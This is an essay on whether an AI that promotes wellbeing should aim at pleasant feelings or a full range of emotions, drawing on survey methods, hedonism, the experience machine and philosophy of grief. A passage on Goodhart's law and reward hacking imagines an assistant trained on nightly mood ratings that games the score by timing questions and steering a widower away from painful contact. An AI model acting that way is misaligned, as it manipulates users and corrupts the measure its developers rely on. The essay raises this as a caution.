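# Should an AI that promotes wellbeing aim at positive feelings or at a full range of emotions?

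## The terms of the dispute: mood, emotional range and flourishing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists of, psychologists have built questionnaires to measure it, and most rich countries now collect figures on it. The same arguments have lately reached the design of artificial intelligence. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Developers who want such a system to improve its users' lives need some account of what an improvement is. One candidate is that people feel good more often. Another is that they feel a full range of emotions, including painful ones, when those emotions serve a purpose or fit the facts.

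The two aims differ most clearly when feeling bad seems right. For example, a man whose wife died two months ago might talk to an AI assistant every evening about his day, about her, and about the jobs in the house that used to be hers. Some evenings he cries. If the assistant changed the subject to football or the grandchildren whenever he mentioned her, he might well go to bed in a better mood. People who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether he would be better off.

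Mourners already use chatbots in much this way, as listeners, companions, emotion coaches and simulations of the dead, according to earlier research brought together in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026). For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who had used simulations of the dead, and *The "Conversation" about Loss* draws on interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots at different phases of their loss. Interviews with so few people can show how they use the technology, but hardly whether it leaves them better off. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026) reviews 30 articles and covers both benefits and risks.

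Some current models already lean, at least in words, against trying to cheer up bereaved people. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audits the mental health treatments that language models recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients, and one of its test cases is uncomplicated bereavement. Some answers suggested support groups. Several mentioned therapies for complicated grief, a lasting and disabling condition that the test case did not involve. One answer said that "grief isn't a problem to solve". That remark favours accepting a full range of emotions, but one line in a single reply is weak evidence of how a model would behave over months of conversation with the same person.

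### How psychologists measure feeling

Most of the evidence on this question comes from asking people how they feel, and the results depend a good deal on how they are asked. Psychologists use "affect" to mean any feeling, including moods and emotions. Their simplest instrument for measuring it is a checklist of emotion words. A widely used one, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), has ten positive words (such as "enthusiastic" and "proud") and ten negative ones (such as "distressed" and "hostile"). In *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, for example, participants rated each word from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

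That scale records how strongly people feel an emotion, but other researchers ask how often they feel it. In *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem*, Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues gave people 18 small groups of related words, such as "angry, irritated, mad", and asked how often they felt each, from "never" to "most of the time". Strength and frequency can differ. A year later, the widower may rarely feel grief but still feel it intensely when he does.

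Answers to both kinds of question depend on memory when they cover more than the present moment. To reduce this dependence, researchers ask sooner and more often. For *Emodiversity, Health, and Well-Being in the Midlife in the United States*, Urban-Wojcik, Mumford and colleagues used daily diaries in which 2,788 adults rated 27 emotions each day for eight days. Phone prompts further shorten the delay between feeling an emotion and reporting it. Participants in *Negative affect instability predicts elevated depressive and generalized anxiety disorder symptoms* answered five short surveys a day for a week, at random times within fixed slots, and rated how strongly they felt each emotion at that moment.

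The delay matters because people misremember how they felt. *Ecological Momentary Assessment versus Weekly Questionnaire Assessment of Change in Depression* reports that, in many studies, people looking back tend to overestimate both their good and bad feelings. O'Brien, Dozo and colleagues (2024), in *SEMA3*, add that long-range questionnaires and momentary surveys do not always agree, and regard the two as complementary. A question about the past month draws on what someone believes about their emotional life, while a momentary prompt records how they feel at the time. The widower might tell an interviewer in June that the spring was unbroken misery, even though his phone had recorded many tolerable afternoons. An assistant that aimed at his feelings would have to choose between those he reported at the time and those he remembered later.

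Statistical offices usually settle for asking about a short, recent period. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes standards for such surveys, recommends asking about yesterday. Its four priority questions, set out in *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), cover how happy, worried, calm and sad a person felt the day before, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD also warns against using these questions with fewer than 2,000 people, because anyone's yesterday may have been untypical and only a large sample evens this out. An assistant with one user can't average across people, so it would need many days of answers before the figure meant much.

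### Positive affect, negative affect and life satisfaction

Positive affect is how much pleasant feeling a person has, and negative affect is how much unpleasant feeling, each usually averaged over several emotions and a period of time. Together, the two averages make up a person's average mood. Researchers score them separately because a person can feel plenty of both in a single day. If the widower laughs with his daughter over an old photograph and weeps an hour later, he would land somewhere in the middle of a single scale from very sad to very happy, and so would a man who had felt nothing all day. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends separate scales for this reason. *Beyond the bipolar* describes the opposite of positive affect as its absence, so feeling one kind of affect does not rule out feeling the other.

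Even psychologists often confuse positive affect with happiness. In the model behind the PANAS, positive affect means only energetic pleasure, typically excitement, and negative affect means agitated displeasure, such as distress. Excitement and distress are close to independent of each other, whereas people who report more happiness consistently report less sadness. In *There is no happiness in positive affect*, LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024) reviewed a random sample of 140 articles and found that over half of those relying on the model showed signs of confusing these two pairs.

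The choice of definition matters for grief. Under the narrow definitions, sadness is not an example of negative affect, and calm marks a low level of negative affect rather than a form of positive affect. A man who went from despair to quiet peace might barely move his positive score. In the broader sense, which is more common outside that model, sadness counts as negative affect and calm as positive affect.

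Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life. The standard question in the OECD module is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again answered from 0 to 10. It is meant to get a considered verdict rather than a report of present mood. The widower could answer 7 on a terrible evening, because he had forty good years and his children are well.

### Four things that go by the name of emotional range

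People mean several different things by a rich or complex emotional life, and Berrios (2019), in *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?*, set out to sort them. Four matter here.

Variety is how many different emotions a person feels and how evenly they are spread. Quoidbach and colleagues named it emodiversity and measured it with an index that ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat. In their example, one person has three moments of joy in a day, another has two of joy and one of contentment, and a third has two of joy and one of anxiety. Subtracting unpleasant moments from pleasant ones puts the first two people level and the third behind. On the variety index, the first person scores zero, having felt only one emotion, and the other two tie above, because the index doesn't distinguish contentment from anxiety. An AI that pursued the balance of feeling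 would therefore have no reason to prefer the second day to the first, while one that pursued variety would have no reason to prefer the second day to the third.

Variability is how much a person's feelings change over time. Someone who is excited at lunch and sad by mid-afternoon has had a variable day, even if she never feels any other emotion.

Granularity is how finely a person tells similar emotions apart. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* gives the example of someone who feels angry at missing a promotion, afraid at bad news about their health and sad at negative feedback, whereas a less granular person would feel a similar mix of all three each time. Researchers estimate granularity by having people rate their emotions repeatedly. If a person's scores for anger, fear and sadness always rise and fall together, their granularity is low.

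Mixed feelings are pleasant and unpleasant emotions felt at the same time. Berrios notes that students about to graduate report more simultaneous happiness and sadness than they do at other times.

These traits are distinct in the data as well as by definition. Berrios describes a week-long study in which nine indicators fell into four mostly independent groups: one for mixed feelings, one for overall variation, one for telling pleasant emotions apart, and one for telling unpleasant emotions apart. Dong and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Evaluation of Emotional Complexity in Daily Life*, also found that a four-factor model fitted their participants' records, though the margin of error on one standard index of fit was wide enough to include a poor fit. Whatever the exact number of factors, a finding that people who tell their emotions apart well cope better with stress, for example,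 would not show that people with more varied emotions do too.

All four also omit what the emotion is about. A man who is low at the graveside and cheerful with his grandchildren may have the same variability score as a man whose moods swing for no reason. People who defend a full range of emotions often mean responsiveness to events, or just the capacity to feel grief or fear when the occasion arises, and a person might keep that capacity for years without using it much. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it, as the death of a loved one merits grief. A checklist of emotion words can't establish whether a feeling was fitting, however often someone fills it in.

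### Hedonic wellbeing, eudaimonic wellbeing and flourishing

Hedonic wellbeing is feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. In survey terms it combines high positive affect, low negative affect and high life satisfaction.

Eudaimonic wellbeing, named after Aristotle's word for the good life, means living well, which includes purpose, growth, autonomy and good relationships. The OECD measures it with a single question on how worthwhile people find the things they do. A widower who takes over his wife's allotment and finds the work worthwhile could score high on this question and low on mood in the same week.

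Flourishing, the broadest of these terms, means that all the main parts of a person's life are going well. Researchers measure it with indices that cover several domains, including health and close relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues stress that which domains belong may vary with culture, stage of life and circumstance.

### Theory, measure and target

Three questions are easy to confuse here: what wellbeing is, how to measure it, and what to tell an AI to increase.

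A theory of wellbeing is an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. Laukkonen and colleagues group these theories into four families. In hedonic theories, wellbeing is happiness (pleasure and satisfaction with life) and freedom from suffering. In conative theories, it is getting what one wants, or would want if better informed. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In perfectionist theories, wellbeing is the exercise of virtue and human excellence.

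A measure is an instrument, such as a questionnaire, that yields a number. One can use a measure without accepting the theory of wellbeing most closely associated with it. For example, a health ministry may ask citizens how happy they are because the answers help predict illness, without taking a view on whether happiness is what makes a life good.

A target is the quantity that developers train or instruct an AI system to increase. Some proposals turn a measure into a target. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), for example, argues that flourishing should become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, with flourishing metrics as the infrastructure. Laukkonen and colleagues also want AI to support flourishing, but they caution against systems that treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

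As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the maxim that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) applies the idea to happiness. If a government makes the result of an accurate national happiness survey its main goal, citizens who dislike the government have a reason to understate their happiness, and its supporters have a reason to overstate it. Officials can also leave prisoners out of the sample or chase up missing replies only in prosperous districts. The survey may then stop being accurate even though its questions haven't changed. These incentives are clear, but the paper offers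 no data on a government that did this.

The same thing can happen with an AI system that has no such motives. Developers cannot write "make his life better" into a training process, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a higher proxy score usually goes with better behaviour early in training, but with further optimisation, superficial correlates of quality start to dominate the score. This is partly because any score is the real thing plus some error, so a search for the very highest scores also finds the largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as extreme errors become more common relative to real gains, further optimisation goes from useless to harmful.

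The assistant might ask the widower each night to rate his mood from 0 to 10. If he answers honestly, the ratings are a useful measure, and his daughter could learn from them that Sundays are the worst. But if the developers train the assistant to raise the rating, the training will reward anything that raises it, including asking just after a joke or discouraging him from ringing the sister-in-law who always makes him cry. A perfect measure of mood would prevent the first problem but not the second, since he really would feel better for not making the call. Whether that counts as a success depends on the theory of wellbeing, which better measurement cannot settle.

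### Four positions

Four answers to the general question deserve serious attention. The first is that an AI should aim at positive feelings, so that over time people have more pleasant emotion and less unpleasant emotion. The second is that it should aim at a full range of emotions, so that people can still feel sadness, anxiety and grief, and do feel them when they serve a purpose or fit the facts. The third is that it should aim at flourishing, which includes health, purpose, character and relationships as well as how people feel. The fourth is that developers should set no such aim and should leave the choice to each person, so that the widower might ask the AI to distract him one month and to listen the next.

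## The case for aiming at positive feelings

People who want an AI to make its users feel good usually rely on hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself and pain the only thing bad. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, defines wellbeing on this view as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He traces the view to Plato's *Protagoras* and names the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham as perhaps the best known of its more recent defenders. Bentham wrote that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets his opening sentences as claiming that pleasure and pain determine both what people will do and what they ought to do. An AI developer could doubt both claims and still accept hedonism about wellbeing. A hedonist can grant that the widower may care more about his wife's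 roses than about his own mood, while holding that the roses do him good only through what he feels.

Pleasure here covers contentment, gratitude and quiet absorption as well as thrills. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2006) argues that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously, and blames its decline on two objections. One is that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine" which reduces every value to a single common denominator, and the other is the experience machine, described below. The paper also distinguishes two accounts of enjoyment. On the first, all enjoyable experiences share a special "feeling tone". On the second, an experience is enjoyable if the person takes a certain attitude to it, such as wanting it. An assistant would need to know which account is right. If the widower wants to sit and cry over the photographs, the second might count that hour as enjoyable, but the first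 would do so only if it felt pleasant.

Hedonists agree that friendship, knowledge and success make a life better, but they hold that these things help by causing pleasure or preventing pain, just as money helps by buying things. If neither friend ever enjoyed a friendship, and it comforted nobody and led to nothing anyone enjoyed, it is hard to say what good it would do either of them. Hedonism explains why, and it also explains what goods as different as friendship and knowledge have in common. This doesn't prove that pleasure is all that makes these goods valuable, since a good friendship might require enjoyment but also be valuable for other reasons.

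### Adding up the moments

In *Objective happiness*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1999) proposed measuring happiness by rating a person's experience at every moment, with positive ratings for good moments, negative ratings for bad ones, and zero for those that are neither. The value of an episode is the sum of its ratings over time, and a person's objective happiness over a period is their average rating. Kahneman accepted that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate systems that can be active together, but still thought a single value for each moment was useful.

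The widower rates each half-hour of two evenings from −5 to +5. On the first, the assistant keeps the conversation on football, and his ratings are 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. On the second, they talk about his wife. He cries, then remembers a holiday that makes him laugh, and his ratings are −3, −2, 2 and 4, an average of 0.25. Judged by average rating, the football evening was clearly better.

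He might remember the tearful evening as the better one. Kahneman reports that people looking back on an episode give special weight to its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If memory simply averaged the most intense moment and the end, the football evening would score 2 and the tearful one 4. Kahneman's measure is based on how people feel at each moment rather than on memory.

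Even so, a hedonist needn't recommend football. If talking about his wife tonight added one point to the total for each of the next ten evenings, he would lose five points tonight and gain ten later. The recommendation therefore depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. A hedonist would think it a mistake for the assistant to score each evening separately, because it would then steer him away from talking about her every time.

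The arithmetic depends on the assumptions that an hour at +1 is half as good as an hour at +2 and that enough mild pleasure can cancel any amount of agony. Kahneman later had doubts about the whole approach. In a 2018 interview, he said that people care more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives.

### What good moods lead to

Someone who rejects hedonism might still want an AI to raise people's moods, if good moods bring health, friends and success. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory gives a reason to expect that they do. It holds that fear and anger narrow attention to the threat at hand, while joy and interest widen it, so that people explore, play and make friends. The skills and friendships they build outlast the mood.

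*The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect* (Lyubomirsky, King and Diener, 2005) collects evidence from 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people. It defines happiness as feeling good often, though not necessarily intensely. Its most relevant evidence for lasting effects comes from longitudinal studies, which measure how happy people are and then follow up, sometimes decades later, to see what happened to them. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

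| Later outcome | People | Simple average | Average weighted by sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 15,080 | .24 | .05 |
| Relationships | 5,106 | .21 | .19 |
| Health | 37,421 | .18 | .09 |

The last two columns differ because the large studies found much weaker correlations than the small ones. In one study of 44 employees, wellbeing correlated at .47 with supervisors' ratings more than three years later. In samples of over 4,000 people, happiness correlated at about .04 with income five years later, after controlling for other factors. On the weighted figures, earlier happiness accounts for under 4% of the differences between people in their later relationships, under 1% in health, and about a quarter of 1% in work. Some of the studies measured optimism or life satisfaction instead of positive affect. A few studies found the opposite effect. For example, among 1,178 people followed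 over their lifetimes, the more cheerful died slightly younger.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers put some participants in a good mood, with sweets, a comic film or a coin left for them to find, and compared them with others. Those in a good mood were more helpful (a weighted average effect size of .37) and more sociable (.49). The gain in creativity and problem solving was smaller (.16). But people who had just seen funny cartoons did worse at syllogisms, and in two experiments, people in a good mood were less able to tell strong arguments from weak ones. All these effects were short-term. Lyubomirsky and colleagues knew of no experiment that had raised people's happiness over a long period and then tracked their success.

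In *Open Hearts Build Lives* (2008), Fredrickson, Cohn and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 139 working adults to learn loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise warm feelings towards themselves and others. The meditators' positive emotions rose over the following weeks, along with resources such as social support and a sense of purpose. This fits the theory well, although meditation may have effects besides improving mood.

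The evidence that happiness helps people live longer has weakened. Liu, Floud and colleagues (2016), in *Does Happiness Itself Directly Affect Mortality?*, followed about 720,000 British women for ten years. Unhappy women died at a higher rate, but mostly because poor health had made them unhappy. Once the researchers adjusted for health and habits at the start, unhappy women were no more likely to die than happy ones.

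It can also be unclear whether an effect of good mood is a benefit. Kosakowski and Kaczmarek (2026) had 210 students watch film clips and then accept or refuse an uneven split of some money. If they refused, neither side got anything. Students with higher positive affect were more likely to accept, while those who had watched distressing clips were more likely to refuse. The researchers count acceptance as helpful behaviour, but others might say that good mood kept students from objecting to a bad deal.

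Broaden-and-build theory also fits some situations better than others. According to Lyubomirsky and colleagues, a good mood signals that life is going well and that it is safe to take on something new. They describe people in a good mood as "free from immediate danger and unmarked by recent loss". The widower doesn't fit that description, because he is still living with his loss. If an assistant lifted his mood, he might start seeing friends again, or he might just feel that things were fine when they weren't. Experiments that use sweets and film clips can't show which would happen.

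### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, knowing you would forget having done so.

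Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, which offers a more pleasant but simulated life. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 students given Nozick's original case chose reality. Opponents of hedonism use this preference as evidence. According to hedonism, only the felt quality of experience matters to wellbeing, so life in the machine would be better for you. If most people still prefer a less pleasant real life, opponents argue, the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is false. This isn't a proof, because people can value something that isn't good for them, and a different explanation of the refusals would weaken the argument.

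Some people refuse the machine for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who turned it down gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the thought experiment, such as that the machine might malfunction. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which are a moral reason to refuse, not a claim about what would be best for themselves.

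Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, is a more serious rival explanation. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift if tastes were evenly divided. To test for the bias, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case. He told people to imagine that they had lived inside a machine so far, and asked if they wanted to leave.

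Philosophers often cite De Brigard's finding that only 13% of people chose to leave a simulation for reality. That was 3 people out of 24, in a version where the real person was a prisoner in a maximum security jail. People could reject that life without any status quo bias. The version in which the real person was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco is more informative, and there people split evenly between leaving and staying. If contact with reality mattered as much to them as Nozick supposed, far more than half should have chosen a comfortable real life.

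Weijers then tried to remove the bias by asking students to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither choice was simply the status quo. Of these students, 55% favoured the machine. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, offers dislike of risk as another explanation for the original refusals. But attachment to one's present life isn't always irrational. *Experience machine experiments* credits the philosopher Basil Smith with the suggestion that people want to keep the relationships they already have, which may be sensible.

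These experiments undermine the original argument without showing that hedonism is true. Newer versions avoid the bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. In the philosopher Shelly Kagan's version, a businessman is happy because he believes his family and colleagues love and respect him. In one life he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for him, which most people find hard to accept. Hedonists reply that people are supposed to judge only his own good, but are influenced by moral disapproval of the deceivers or admiration for a life that really helps others.

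Another variant is closer to what an AI assistant might do. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel good but leaves their view of the world intact, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the choice is now between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. The widower on such a pill would know that his wife was dead and feel fine about it. People seem about equally divided on that, though some may have found a pill less alarming than a machine.

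### Pursuing happiness and being made happy

Another objection is to the pursuit of happiness rather than to the theory. John Stuart Mill thought that people find happiness by aiming at something else, and wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." The philosopher Henry Sidgwick later called this the paradox of hedonism.

*Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies of women. In the first, women who placed a very high value on happiness reported lower wellbeing than others, but only if they had little stress in their lives. In the second, some women read a fake newspaper article praising happiness before watching a film. A happy film then cheered them less than it cheered women who hadn't read that article, partly because they were disappointed with how they felt. The article made no such difference to women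 who watched a sad film. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect to be happy notice when they fall short, especially when nothing in their circumstances accounts for it.

*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough. Wanting to be happy had no clear link with lower wellbeing. Worrying was linked to lower wellbeing, and people who worried tended to judge their own feelings harshly even during pleasant events. So the problem seems to be checking and judging one's mood, rather than wanting to be happy.

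The experiments on good moods suggest that this objection need not apply when someone else does the pursuing. People who found a coin or saw a comic film felt better without having set themselves a standard they could fall short of. An assistant that put the widower in touch with an old friend could work in the same way, but one that showed him a graph of his nightly mood ratings would be teaching him to check and judge his feelings. The objection is therefore more a reason to hide the target from the user than to reject it, though hiding it raises a problem of honesty.

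A hedonistic assistant doesn't have to fight every bad feeling either. In *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts*, Ford, Lam and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 1,000 people, had a second group give a stressful speech, and asked a third to keep diaries for two weeks. People who habitually accepted their negative emotions, without judging them, felt less negative emotion under stress. In the diary group, they were also in better psychological health six months later. The studies measured a habit people already had, so they can't show that teaching acceptance would have the same effect. If it did, a hedonistic assistant would have good reason to let the widower cry, because he would probably feel less bad in the long run.

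### Raising the whole scale of feeling

Hedonists still have to answer the claim that bad feelings are useful, as fear is when it keeps people away from cliffs. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert compares emotion to a compass, and says that one "perpetually stuck on north is worthless". The British philosopher David Pearce gives the most ambitious answer. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that sadness and anxiety evolved because they helped our genes to spread, often at our expense. He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and predicts this will happen over the next thousand years or so. People would still have ups and downs, but even the downs would feel better than neutral.

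*Life in the Far North*, an essay from BLTC, the organisation through which Pearce publishes, explains how this could work. On this account, behaviour depends on the differences between feelings, not their absolute level. If the widower's worst evening rates −3 and his best +4, adding 6 to everything would make them 3 and 10. The gap would still be 7, so he would have just as much reason to prefer the better evening. The essay cites David Hume's suggestion in 1779 that hungry animals could feel "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain and would still look for food. It also cites people with unusually cheerful temperaments, who are happy nearly all the time but still have favourite activities and find some days better than others.

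Pearce distinguishes raising a person's usual level of happiness from wiring up the brain's pleasure centres. Experimenters have done the latter to rats, which then neglected food and sleep. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he adds that raising a person's usual level of happiness would preserve most of their values, memories and preferences, whereas uniform bliss would seem to leave no recognisable person.

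The proposal assumes that a smaller pleasure can do everything a pain does. That is plausible for choosing between two restaurants, but less obvious for letting go of a hot pan, where the feeling has to override whatever else the person is enjoying. Pearce's own description of mania gives another reason for doubt, because he says that euphoric people find it hard to see that anything could be wrong when everything feels right. He would reply that mania is badly regulated happiness and that future biology could do better. *The End of Suffering*, in Philosophy Now, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks that there is something bad about all suffering but that much of it "currently has an important instrumental function". His view allows that biology could change as Pearce hopes, but people whose brains haven't changed would still need that function.

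Pearce also assumes that only the information in a bad feeling is worth keeping. If the widower's scale were raised, he would feel mildly happy at his wife's grave and would know from the dip in his mood that he had lost something. Anyone who thinks her death merits sorrow will say that mild happiness is the wrong feeling, even if he has the right information.

An AI assistant that works by conversation couldn't carry out this plan in any case. It can change what the widower thinks about and whom he sees, but it can't add 6 to every moment of his life. If it steers him away from painful subjects, his bad evenings improve while his good ones stay the same, which shrinks the gap Pearce wants to preserve.

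## The case for aiming at a full range of emotions

People who want an AI to leave room for painful feelings have three reasons, often without distinguishing them. The first is that emotional variety is healthy in itself. The second is that emotions should fit what happens, so people should feel sad about losses and afraid of dangers. The third is that a varied life is good in its own way, even if it is not especially happy or meaningful.

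These reasons call for different behavior from the assistant. If emotional variety is healthy, the assistant should notice which emotions the widower hasn't felt lately and try to evoke them. If emotions should fit his situation, it should help him see that situation accurately and let the feelings follow. If a varied life is good, it should get him out of the house to do something he has never done.

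### Variety as a source of health

The argument from variety rests on an analogy with ecology. An ecosystem with many species, none too dominant, tends to recover better from shocks. If drought kills one kind of grass, another can take over. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that a varied emotional life may bring similar benefits, and cite research linking flexibility in body and mind to better mental functioning and resistance to disease. They add that a specific emotion, such as anger or shame, gives people a better idea of what to do than just feeling bad does.

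The analogy can guide an AI only if three things are true. First, people with more varied emotions must be healthier than others with the same average mood, as Quoidbach and colleagues report. Second, the variety must cause the better health, whereas depression might instead narrow what people feel. Third, unpleasant emotions must contribute to the benefit, because if varying the pleasant ones were enough, a hedonist could recommend that too.

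Even then, the comparison with species is loose, because while one grass can replace another, it is hard to see how guilt could replace fear. If each emotion suits a particular kind of situation, that is a reason to feel the emotion that fits the situation rather than to aim for a good mixture.

The variety index is also, oddly, highest when someone feels every emotion on the list equally often. Half of the 18 emotions in Quoidbach and colleagues' first survey were unpleasant, so a person with the highest possible score would feel shame, disgust and contempt as often as joy, love and gratitude.

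### Emotions that fit their objects

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call their theory of fitting emotion rational sentimentalism, and it covers values such as being funny, shameful, disgusting or fearsome. On this theory, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, whether or not anyone laughs (Olson 2023, reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*).

D'Arms gives a clearer example in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, a 2016 interview with Andrea Scarantino. A gay teenager has become convinced that his orientation is no worse than any other, but still feels deeply ashamed because his family and society condemn it. When he says it is nothing to be ashamed of, he means that shame doesn't fit his orientation, whatever he or the people around him feel.

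D'Arms and Jacobson, in Yao's summary, distinguish whether an emotion is morally right to feel from whether it fits, meaning that it represents its object accurately. They call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, a racist joke might be funny even though it would be wrong to be amused. An emotion can also be admirable without fitting. If a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own, guilt doesn't fit, but people would think better of him for feeling it.

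Whether an emotion fits its object is also separate from whether it is useful. Schönherr (2020), in *Two problems of fitting grief*, describes an evil dictator who promises not to torture you if you admire her. You would then have a reason to admire her, but she would be no more admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. The pain of grief gives the widower the same kind of reason to want his grief to stop, but it has no bearing on whether his wife's death merits grief.

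An assistant that aimed at fit would therefore try to relieve some bad feelings but not others. It would try to free the teenager from his shame, calm a nervous flyer who knows that planes are safer than cars, and reduce someone's fury at a late train to mild irritation. But it would leave the widower's grief alone. Aiming at fit might improve average mood a good deal for an anxious person who faces few real dangers.

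Deciding which emotions fit a situation can be difficult. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger as sometimes fitting because it reflects a human concern that is deep, meaning that removing it would be impossible or very damaging, and wide, meaning that many other commitments and tendencies support it. Olson points out that hostility to outsiders might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can discredit some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it couldn't discredit anger as well. An assistant can know that grief fits the death of a wife without settling this question, but it would have more trouble judging whether a user's fury at his brother over a will is fitting.

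### What quick recovery might cost

Grief is the hardest case for fit because it hurts so much and many people get over it sooner than they expect. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller starts from psychological research on bereaved spouses. In one study, the spouses had more symptoms of depression than a comparison group only at two months after the death. Across studies, about 10% of bereaved people felt dramatically better than before. Moller acknowledges that others never recover, and that the risk of dying rises sharply after the loss of a spouse.

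Some people will find these results simply encouraging. They may hold what Moller calls the Adaptive Theory, that bereaved people should ideally react in whatever way is best for themselves. Moller rejects the common objection that people who recover quickly never cared, because they made sacrifices for their spouses and suffered over even their spouses' small misfortunes. Academics who fail to get tenure also recover within months, though nobody doubts that they wanted it.

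He offers two other reasons for regret. One concerns how much the person who died mattered. A baseball player matters to his team partly because it would struggle without him. If a widow is soon happy and married again, her first husband seems to have filled a role that someone else could fill almost as well.

The other reason, which matters more for an AI, is that resilience "deprives us of insight into our own condition," as Moller puts it. Moller suggests that people perceive value partly through their emotions, much as they perceive colour through their eyes. Someone can know that their wife is dead without having taken it in, and taking it in seems to require feeling something. The loss is just as great after two months, but a survivor whose feeling has mostly gone no longer grasps how great it is.

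To support this, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would risk their lives for their spouses but are unmoved when they die. Most people find this troubling. If it is, Moller argues, there must be something to regret in ordinary recovery too, though much less. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, whose grief is as raw after fifty years as after half an hour. He argues that ordinary mourners lose something that the Sub-resilient keep. He therefore doesn't accept that ordinary recovery is a healthy middle way in the sense that courage is one between cowardice and rashness, because brave people don't miss the benefits of cowardice.

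Moller accepts that our present resilience may be best overall, and argues only that we lose insight as the pain fades. That link is doubtful, because a widower who cries once a month may understand his marriage better than he did in the first week, when he could hardly think. Smuts (2015), in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, agrees that lost insight is a real concern but thinks what dismays people is the prospect that the survivor will stop caring about the person who died. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, reply to arguments that someone who recovers within two or three months has failed the dead. But if either Moller or Smuts is right, an assistant that hurried the widower through his grief could harm him in a way that mood ratings would not detect.

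### Grief as a source of self-knowledge

Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, agrees with Moller that insight is at stake but denies that the amount of suffering measures it. He describes grief as a process rather than a single feeling, one that can include anger, anxiety and joy as well as sadness. It keeps drawing a person's attention back to how their relationship with the dead person has changed, which they don't yet understand. The widower, for example, can still forgive his wife and look after her roses, but he can no longer make plans with her or be forgiven by her.

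People build their plans and their sense of who they are around those they love, so working out their changed relationship with someone who has died can teach them about themselves. Cholbi describes a doctor who followed a parent into medicine. When the parent dies, she may realise that she chose the career to win approval she can no longer seek. Or she may decide that the career was a good choice, even though she had a bad reason for choosing it.

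So quick recovery is regrettable only if the grieving stopped before it taught the person anything. Someone whose marriage was open and mature might miss his wife without much distress and still learn what there was to learn, while someone else might suffer for months and learn nothing. Cholbi calls distress "quasi-grief" when the person never attends to the relationship, and thinks it likely in people who suppress grief through distraction or denial. That is a reason for an assistant not to change the subject to football every time. It might instead ask the widower which of his wife's things he wants to keep, and why, but it would have no reason to try to make him cry.

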